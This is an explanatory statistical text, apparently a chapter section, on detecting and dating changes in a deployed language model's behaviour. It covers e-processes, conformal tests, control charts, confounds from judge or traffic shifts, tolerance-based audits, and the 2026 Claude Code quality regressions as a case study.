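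## Repeating the test as new outputs arrive

A permutation test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test of a finished log, not to a series of weekly tests. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) points out that tests designed for a fixed sample raise too many false alarms when applied repeatedly. If each weekly test uses new, independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Hourly tests at a stricter level of 0.1% still produce about nine false alarms a year ($8{,}760 \times 0.001$).

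Consecutive tests often share data. A weekly test on the last twelve weeks of answers, for example, shares eleven of those weeks with the previous test, so one unusual week can set off several false alarms in a row. The average number of false alarms stays the same, because each test still has a 5% chance of one. But because the alarms cluster, the chance of at least one during the year is lower than the 93% for 52 independent tests.

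The chance of at least one false alarm can be much lower when each test uses all the outputs logged so far than when each uses only new ones. For a simple 5% test of whether an average equals a known value, repeating the test 52 times at even intervals as the record grows gives about a 32% chance of a false alarm. That chance still approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

### Three ways to limit false alarms

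Let $T$ be the time of a monitor's first alarm. Song distinguishes three limits on false alarms, each describing how the monitor behaves if nothing ever changes.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average run length | $\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \gamma$ |
| False alarms up to a fixed horizon $H$ | $\Pr(T \le H) \le \alpha$ |
| False alarms over the whole stream | $\Pr(T < \infty) \le \alpha$ |

A monitor with a long average run length can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Suppose independent hourly tests each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. The time to the first false alarm then has a geometric distribution with a mean of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The chance of at least one false alarm is 63% within those 1,000 hours and 99.98% within a year, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

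The average run length can also hide very early false alarms. A monitor that raised a false alarm in its first hour half the time, and otherwise never raised one, would have an infinite average.

The whole-stream limit is the strictest because it caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a cap of 5%, if no change occurs, the monitor has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. Its average run length is therefore infinite, and its false-alarm rate up to any horizon is at most 5%. However, it takes longer to detect real changes, especially late ones.

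### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet has no expected profit, and the chance that it returns 20 dollars or more is at most 1/20. A large payoff is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

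An *e-process* is a running measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most one no matter when the analyst stops, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An analyst can therefore check it every hour and raise an alarm when it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A single e-process starts when monitoring starts, so it may have lost most of its capital by the time a change happens. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new e-process at every time step. Their e-CUSUM keeps the largest of these e-processes, and their e-SR, named after the statisticians Shiryaev and Roberts, adds them all up. If each new observation multiplies the evidence by $L_n$, both are easy to update:

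$$M_n^{\mathrm{CU}} = L_n \max(M_{n-1}^{\mathrm{CU}}, 1), \qquad M_n^{\mathrm{SR}} = L_n\,(M_{n-1}^{\mathrm{SR}} + 1)$$

Both start at zero. In the earlier example, the developer's model gave the record 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 is a refusal. Her null hypothesis could be that each day's chance of a refusal, given everything before it, is at most one half. She bets half her capital on a refusal at even odds, so a refusal multiplies her capital by 1.5 and an answer multiplies it by 0.5.

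| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single e-process | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| e-CUSUM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| e-SR | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 4.36 | 8.04 | 13.56 |

If the model refuses every day from then on, the e-SR passes 100 on day 13, the e-CUSUM on day 17 and the single e-process on day 23.

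The e-SR is quicker because its guarantee is weaker. Its value is the balance of an account into which the developer pays one dollar a day. If the bets are not in her favor, the expected balance when she stops is at most the expected number of dollars she has paid in. An alarm at 100 requires a balance of at least 100 dollars, so she must have paid in at least 100 dollars on average, and the average run length is at least 100 days. The same bound holds for the e-CUSUM because it is never larger than the e-SR. Shin and colleagues recommend the e-SR when both use the threshold $1/\alpha$, because it detects changes sooner with the same guarantee.

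The method does not require identically distributed data. Shin and colleagues applied it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was −1 or worse. They set the monitor to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

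The bets must still be fair given the past. Suppose an unchanged model refuses half the time overall but repeats the previous day's decision with probability 0.75. After a refusal, the developer's bet multiplies her capital by 1.25 on average. Her null hypothesis is false even though the model hasn't changed, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### What each limit costs in delay

E-processes make it possible to compare the delays. Suppose the evidence doubles every hour after a change, and a new e-process starts every hour.

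To guarantee an average run length of 1,000 hours, the monitor needs a threshold of 1,000, which the evidence passes after 10 hours. To keep the chance of a false alarm within a year at 5%, an analyst can divide the 5% equally among the 8,760 starting times. This raises the threshold to 175,200 and the delay to 18 hours.

To apply the 5% limit to the whole stream, the analyst has to divide it among infinitely many starting times, so later ones must get smaller and smaller shares. One way is to give the e-process that starts in hour $s$ a share proportional to $1/s^2$. A change in the first hour then takes 6 hours to detect, and a change at the end of the first year takes 32 hours. Each further doubling of the time before the change adds two hours. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change under a whole-stream limit, but need not grow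 under an average-run-length limit.

### Many p-values from one baseline

In Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues use a permutation test to compare each new fingerprint of 800 short answers with the same baseline. This produces a sequence of p-values that they have to combine. They use e-value methods and cite general work on the subject, but do not specify how they convert the p-values to e-values or combine the results.

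How the p-values are combined matters because they are dependent. If the baseline happens to contain unusual answers, every later fingerprint will look different from it, and many p-values will be small together even if the endpoint never changes.

Multiplying e-values is safe only if each one has an expected value of at most one *given the earlier ones*. Suppose a single fair coin toss sets ten e-values all to 0 or all to 2. Each has an expected value of one, but their product is 0 or 1,024, with an expected value of 512. Their average is 0 or 2, with an expected value of one. The average of a fixed number of e-values is always an e-value, even if they depend on each other.

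Averaging e-values is not safe if the analyst uses them to decide when to stop. For example, suppose two independent e-values are each 0 or 2 with equal probability under the null hypothesis. If the analyst stops when the first is 2 and otherwise averages it with the second, the expected result is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 for a valid e-value.

A shared baseline can make false alarms much more common. In a simplified model, each fingerprint yields one average with normally distributed noise, and the analyst converts each p-value into the e-value $1/(2\sqrt p)$, a standard choice, and multiplies the results. If the baseline average is two standard errors from its long-run value, 22% of later p-values fall below 0.05 instead of 5%. The product then typically grows by 40% per fingerprint and passes 100 after about 14 fingerprints. For about 16% of baselines, the product grows without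 limit even though nothing has changed. A valid e-process would reach 100 at most 1% of the time when nothing has changed.

Collecting a baseline ten times as large would reduce that 16% to about 1%, but would take 8,000 requests. Stability Monitor instead replaces its baseline only after it declares a change, and the new baseline can be just as unrepresentative by chance as the old one. These figures do not give the system's actual false-alarm rate, which depends on its undisclosed rule and on how the energy distance behaves over many prompts.

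A separate problem is that Leshin and colleagues compute their p-values without the added 1, so a p-value can be zero. The conversion above turns a p-value of zero into infinite evidence, so a single set of shuffles could trigger an alarm by chance.

### Betting against exchangeability

Ranking each new answer among all the earlier ones avoids the shared baseline. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews tests that work this way, called *conformal test martingales*. The analyst gives each answer a score $\alpha_i$ for how strange it looks among the answers so far, then computes

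$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : \alpha_i > \alpha_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n}$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the answers are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though each one uses the whole log. The analyst can therefore bet against that pattern and multiply the results.

A simple bet multiplies the capital by $1 + \epsilon(p_n - \frac12)$. With $\epsilon = -1$, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simple Jumper strategy, in which the gambler divides the capital equally among $\epsilon = -1$, 0 and 1, and after each bet redistributes 1% of the total equally among them. Most of the money won on small p-values stays at $\epsilon = -1$, but the redistribution lets the gambler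 switch if the pattern changes. If the data are exchangeable, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a capital of 100 is at most 1%.

These bets detect only shifts in the average p-value. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets, such as one based on $6p^2 - 6p + 1$. This bet gains when p-values collect near both 0 and 1 or, with the sign reversed, near the middle. Such a pattern could appear if a model's answers became more variable while their average stayed the same.

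The choice of strangeness score strongly affects the delay. Vovk and colleagues trained algorithms to predict the quality of white wines, then monitored their errors on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for one algorithm's signed errors and 720 for another algorithm's absolute errors. In the second case, more than a quarter of the runs raised no alarm. In some runs, the capital stopped growing because so many red wines had arrived that new ones no longer looked strange.

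Capital also shrinks over a long period without a shift. Vovk bet on 9,298 handwritten digits from a standard data set. With the digits in their original order, which is not random, the capital grew from 1 to $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. After he shuffled them, it fell to 0.014, and reaching 100 from there would take a 7,000-fold gain. Conformal versions of the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures avoid this problem by restarting the bets at every step. Vovk proves that their average run length is at least the threshold.

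### Why an unchanged model can still set off the alarm

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends sequential tests of exchangeability for monitoring deployed learning algorithms. But an autocorrelated log is not exchangeable, so a sufficiently powerful test should eventually raise an alarm, correctly rejecting exchangeability, even if the model never changes.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues construct such a test for series of zeros and ones in *Testing exchangeability* (2021). They prove that betting directly on each next flag cannot work, because a strategy that never favors the gambler under any exchangeable distribution can never raise the capital above its starting value. Conformal tests avoid this problem by betting on p-values instead of on the flags.

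Ramdas and colleagues use a different kind of e-process, the ratio of two likelihoods for the series so far. The numerator is the likelihood under a model in which each entry depends on the previous one, averaged over the possible strengths of that dependence. The denominator is the likelihood under a model in which all entries are independent, with the rate that fits the data best. If the entries do depend on their predecessors, the ratio grows exponentially.

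The model that refuses half the time and repeats its previous decision with probability 0.75 has a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring entries. Under Ramdas and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.13 per entry in the long run. The evidence should typically pass 100 after about 65 entries, even though the refusal rate is constant.

They also tested whether rainy days in north London are exchangeable, using 4,404 days of records from 2007 to 2019, and found overwhelming evidence that they are not. This can happen without any change in the climate, because wet days tend to follow wet days.

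The same e-process also grows when the rate changes. It rose above $10^{20}$ when Ramdas and colleagues simulated 5,000 independent entries with a rate of 10% followed by 5,000 with a rate of 40%. A large value can therefore result from either a change in the refusal rate or ordinary persistence.

Tests of exchangeability differ in how quickly they react to autocorrelation. The Simple Jumper gains capital during long runs of high or low p-values and may gain little from correlation that fades within a few entries. *Conformal testing* (2021) designs bets for dependence between neighboring entries. If a monitor raises no alarm on an autocorrelated log, its bets may be poor at detecting the autocorrelation.

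Treating whole sessions or weeks as single observations can restore exchangeability, as it does for a retrospective test, but it slows detection. Each Simple Jumper bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, so with one bet a week, the capital takes at least 12 weeks to grow from 1 to an alarm threshold of 100.

### Control charts and a stable historical period

A control chart tests whether the log still behaves as it did during a chosen reference period. Unlike a test of exchangeability, it can therefore treat autocorrelation as normal. The classical CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, tracks

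$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + X_n - \mu_0 - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_n$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Here $\mu_0$ is the average score in the reference period and $k$ is an allowance for small deviations. The chart accumulates scores above $\mu_0 + k$ and returns to zero when they fall away. A second chart with the signs reversed detects decreases.

The Page–Hinkley chart, common in machine learning, usually replaces $\mu_0$ with the average of all scores so far:

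$$m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - \bar X_i - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_n - \min_{j \le n} m_j > \lambda$$

The two charts are identical if a fixed $\mu_0$ replaces the running average and $\delta = k$. The running average removes the need for a reference average, but after a change it gradually moves toward the new level. If the scores shift after 50 entries, the average is halfway to the new level after another 50. Song describes a similar risk for detectors that compare recent data with a moving reference, because there is no difference left to detect once both come from after the change.

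For independent, normally distributed scores, a CUSUM chart with $k$ at half a standard deviation and $h$ at five raises a false alarm about once every 940 entries and detects a rise of one standard deviation after about ten entries. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation gives an average of fewer than 100 entries between false alarms. The textbook threshold fails on autocorrelated data because, like shuffling single entries, it requires independent scores.

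A developer can avoid this by running the chart on a stable historical log in its original order and raising $h$ until false alarms are rare enough. The threshold then accounts for the log's autocorrelation and daily cycles. This method does not require exchangeable entries, but it assumes that the future will resemble the past. According to Song, such charts can approximately control the chance of a false alarm up to a chosen horizon, and the approximation improves as the historical sample grows.

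The historical period must contain every kind of variation the developer wants to ignore. For a production log, this includes busy and quiet hours, complete weeks, the usual mix of customers and the provider's routine moves between servers. If the period covers only quiet weeks, the first busy week will set off the alarm. The period must also exclude the changes the developer wants to detect. An unnoticed update during the period makes normal variation look larger, which raises the threshold and hides later updates of the same size.

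The period also has to be long. Ninety days of hourly scores should contain about two false alarms if the average run length is 1,000 hours, but could easily contain two if it is 500 or 2,000 hours. An error in $\mu_0$ changes the average run length too, as an unlucky fingerprint does. With 100 independent historical scores, the estimated average is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. If it is too low by that much, the average run length of the chart above falls from about 940 entries to about 415. If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.5, the same precision requires 300 scores.

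Some products may never have a stable period. Xie warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or their inputs adapt. Shin and colleagues note that without a stationary process or enough representative history, even a valid threshold can be hard to compute. In that case they use the threshold $1/\alpha$, which needs no history but requires bets that are fair given the past.

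The old reference period is also no longer useful after a confirmed update. If the model's normal refusal rate has moved from 4% to 6%, a chart centered on 4% will keep raising alarms. The developer has to collect data for a new reference period, which takes several weeks if the traffic has a weekly cycle. A second update during those weeks may become part of the new baseline.

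## What a detected split shows about the model

If a change-point test is well calibrated, a small p-value is good evidence that the numbers in the log changed. A developer who wants to complain to the provider needs to establish four claims:

1. The logged numbers changed.
2. The distribution of the model's answers changed.
3. The model now responds differently to the same prompts.
4. The difference matters.

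In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) treat a distribution of scores as depending on the prompts, the model and the scoring function. A change in any of these can shift the scores.

### When the judge changes

If a judge model grades the answers, a developer who has saved the answers can regrade old ones to check whether the judge has changed. Suppose she sends today's judge 200 random answers from before the split. If the judge hasn't changed, about as many grades should rise as fall. If 30 fall, 10 rise and 160 stay the same, an exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.002, so the judge has probably become stricter.

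An analyst can have the current judge regrade answers from both sides of the split in random order. If the difference disappears, a change in the judge caused it. The random order keeps any drift in the judge during regrading from correlating with the dates of the answers.

A fixed scoring rule can also stop measuring what it used to. A program that counts refusals by searching for "I can't help with that" will report a drop if the model starts to write "I'm not able to assist" instead, even if it refuses as often as before.

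A split in a series of embeddings does not show which feature of the answers changed. Song discusses a similar problem in a record of which of 96 people came near each other on 232 days. A scan of the daily contact networks found a change on December 15, 2004, during finals week. The scan responds both to who meets whom and to how many pairs meet, so its peak does not show which changed. After an embedding scan, a developer can scan simpler series, such as length, language or refusals, provided she accounts for the extra searches.

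### When the traffic changes

Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests about cooking and 12% of requests about medicine, and medicine's share of the traffic rises from 20% to 50%. If category $c$ has share $w_c$ and refusal rate $r_c$, the overall rate is $\sum_c w_c r_c$:

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 4\%, \qquad 0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 12\% = 7\%$$

The overall refusal rate rises from 4% to 7%, although the model treats each kind of request as before. With 10,000 independent answers on each side of the split, the difference is about nine times its standard error. Shuffling blocks or sessions doesn't solve this problem, because the distribution of answers in the log did change.

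A shift in traffic can also hide a change in the model. If the refusal rates rise to 3% for cooking and 18% for medicine while medicine's share falls from 20% to 7%, the overall rate stays at about 4%.

One remedy is to label each request by topic and shuffle answers only within topics. Every shuffled copy then has the same number of medical requests on each side of a split as the original log, so the refusal rate in the copies also rises from about 4% to about 7%. Song's general argument for permutation tests covers this restricted shuffle, so the false-alarm guarantee holds if answers on the same topic are exchangeable. Answers that are autocorrelated within a topic don't meet this condition.

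The developer should also subtract each topic's average refusal rate from its flags before scanning. Otherwise the traffic shift produces a high CUSUM in every copy. If the model became less likely to refuse at the same time, the original log would have a lower maximum than the copies, and the test would miss the change. The topic labels should depend only on the prompts, because a change in the model could otherwise move answers from one category to another.

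If the categories are too coarse, a change in the mix of requests can still look like a change in the model. Suppose half the medical requests ask about drug doses, and the model refuses 20% of those and 4% of the rest. Its average refusal rate is 12%. If dose questions grow to three quarters of medical requests, the average rises to 16% with no change in the model. Shuffling within "medicine" can then produce a false alarm about the model, and a longer log makes one more likely.

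Finer categories reduce this risk but contain fewer answers, and a topic that appears on only one side of a split can't be compared across it. A more direct check is to resend a sample of old prompts and compare each new answer with the logged one. The developer must also reproduce the earlier conversation, the system prompt and the settings, since the user's text is only part of the model's input.

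### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, changes to the rest of the input made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse for many users. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product and reported that it did not affect the API.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent |
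| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it in the product, then reversed it after complaints. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The new system prompt had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the fault by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

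Probes sent only to the API would have missed all three changes, because they set their own effort level and system prompt, and a one-question probe has no earlier reasoning for the bug to remove. Probes sent through Claude Code could have detected the lower effort and the new system prompt, but could have detected the bug only in a session that was resumed after an hour idle.

The strongest reason to test production logs, despite their dependence, is that they contain the affected sessions. Even so, they would not have made the Claude Code problems easy to detect. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

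Separate scans for different kinds of session can help. If 10% of sessions resume after an hour's pause, detecting the bug by scanning all sessions takes a log about ten times as long as scanning only the resumed ones. Small customers would still struggle to detect the system prompt's effect. If a tool's success rate falls from 50% to 47% on a known date, a test at the 5% level needs about 4,400 independent sessions on each side of that date for 80% power, and the prompt change lasted only four days.

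A detected split also doesn't show why a provider made a change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation that Anthropic had weakened Claude to cut costs or free computing power for its Mythos model. The company confirmed that it had lowered Claude's effort setting but denied that motive.

### How large a change to tolerate

With a million independent answers on each side of a split, an ordinary permutation test would flag a rise in refusals from 4.0% to 4.1%, because the rise is 3.6 times its standard error. Few users would notice a change that small.

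Richter and colleagues instead test whether the change is larger than a chosen tolerance, $\epsilon$. Their null hypothesis is

$$H_0: D(P_M, P_{M'}) \le \epsilon$$

where $P_M$ and $P_{M'}$ are the score distributions of the baseline and current models. To measure the distance $D$, they consider functions $\varphi$ that a small neural network can compute from a score, with values between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below one half. $D$ is the largest difference that any such function can produce between the two models' averages. For refusal flags, it equals at most $2q$ times the difference in refusal rates. With $q$ close to one half, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a change of about one percentage point.

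The test sends each prompt to both models and scores the answers, giving $b$ for the baseline and $b'$ for the current model. A network trained on earlier answers supplies $\varphi$, and each pair of scores multiplies the evidence by

$$\frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^\epsilon}$$

If the distance is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is no more than $e^\epsilon$. The evidence is therefore an e-process, so an alarm threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

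Both models answer the same prompts and the same scoring function grades both, so a shift in traffic or an update to the judge cannot by itself create a difference. But the auditor needs continued access to the baseline model, which a customer of a closed API may not have.

Richter and colleagues first tried the method with the tolerance set to zero. They removed the safety training from three open-weight models, making ten altered versions of each, and scored the toxicity of the models' answers. With up to 2,000 samples per run and 48 runs per version, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, false-alarm rates stayed below 5% in 24 runs of 4,000 samples.

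To choose a tolerance, they measured the effect of changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which an auditor might consider harmless, and found a distance of 0.0038. They then trained five versions of the model on unrelated tasks and ran 24 tests of 4,000 samples on each. At low tolerances the test flagged every version in every run. It flagged a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, three of 24 runs raised an alarm at two tolerances that should have allowed the change. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

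The tolerance for translation was 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. Aya-23-8B, a different model, had much better translation scores, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

A tolerance set for the whole distribution can allow a serious change in a small part of it. If a model starts refusing half of the requests in a category that makes up 1% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises by at most half a percentage point, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. A developer can set separate tolerances for the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

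An analyst who finds a change with a scan should measure its size on fresh data. The scan selects a split because the difference there is large, so that difference tends to exaggerate the change. Answers collected after the scan give a fairer estimate of the new level.

### A range of possible dates

The strongest split gives one date, but nearby dates often fit the log almost as well. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to construct a *confidence set*, a list of dates that includes the true date with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

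The method tests each possible split point $t$ in the log. If the change came right after entry $t$, the entries up to $t$ should be exchangeable among themselves, and so should the later ones. As in a conformal test martingale, the method ranks each entry's score among those seen so far, working forward from the start of the log to $t$ and backward from the end to $t+1$. At the true split, the ranks on each side are spread evenly. At a wrong split, one side contains entries from both periods, which tends to make its ranks uneven.

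For each date $t$, the method computes a p-value for the unevenness on each side and combines the two into $p_t$. The 95% confidence set contains every date with $p_t > 0.05$. It needs no correction for the number of dates tested, because only the test at the true date can wrongly exclude that date. The method also tests the possibility that nothing changed. If that possibility remains in the set, the log may contain no change.

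In one experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas put 400 positive film reviews before 600 negative ones. The confidence set for the change point ran from review 368 to review 420. When the share of positive reviews fell only from 60% to 40%, the set contained 280 possible change points, nearly all between reviews 200 and 475. In a log with 100 answers a day, 280 answers would be almost three days of output.

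Methods that assume more about the data can be much more precise. For a shift of two standard deviations in 1,000 normally distributed values, Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method produced sets with an average width of 42 entries, compared with 1.3 for a method designed for such data. But on data with far more extreme values, the specialized method's sets contained the true date of the shift only 12% of the time, compared with 97% for theirs.

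The guarantee requires exchangeable entries within each period and independence between the two periods. Autocorrelation violates these assumptions even when the log is split at the true date, so the method may exclude that date from its confidence set too often. In some logs it may exclude every date, which is a useful warning that the assumptions are wrong. Multiple changes in one log cause a similar problem. If a log contained all three Claude Code changes, no single split would leave two uniform periods. Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest isolating each change first, but they call the resulting confidence sets heuristic.

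*Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) reports narrower confidence sets for independent observations. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) gives a way to turn a change date from another method, such as a neural network, into an interval with guaranteed coverage. If a log ends because a monitor raised an alarm, the analysis must account for the fact that the decision to stop depended on the data. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) provides confidence sets for that case.

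### Matching the date to a release

A developer can compare the confidence set with the provider's release records, but a match means little if releases are frequent. Claude Code's changelog lists ten versions on seven of the nine days from April 10 to April 18, 2026, so any three-day confidence set then would include at least one. The records can also omit the important change. The entries for April 16 list more than 30 changes but not the new length limits in the system prompt. It is much stronger evidence when a provider confirms a specific cause, as Parasail did with its hardware switch.

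A dispute over Claude Code shows how a matching date can mislead. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 session logs. It dated a drop in quality to March 8, the day the share of hidden reasoning passed 50%, and concluded that a rollout hiding the model's reasoning was connected to the decline. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the rollout affected only the display. He pointed instead to a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think and to a lower default effort level, which he dated to March 3. Outsiders can't verify his explanation from the logs, but the February change fits the analysis's own finding that estimated reasoning length had fallen by about two thirds before the rollout began.

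The logs don't clearly support March 8 as the date of the change either. The number of files the model read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 1.6 in the last, too gradually for a single date to describe the decline well. A CUSUM scan of the ten weekly figures puts the change at the week of February 16, while Pettitt's score puts it at the week of March 2, with the following week a close second.

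The workload changed as well. benvanik ran at most three parallel sessions in February and sometimes ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Recorded API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341 a month. The analysis attributes the rise partly to this expansion and partly to wasted work by a worse model. New projects could change how many files the model reads per edit even if the model stayed the same.

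A reversal is a better test than one matching date. If the suspected change caused the shift, the numbers should shift back when the provider undoes that change. Benvanik's data end on April 1, six days before Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, so they can't be used for this test.
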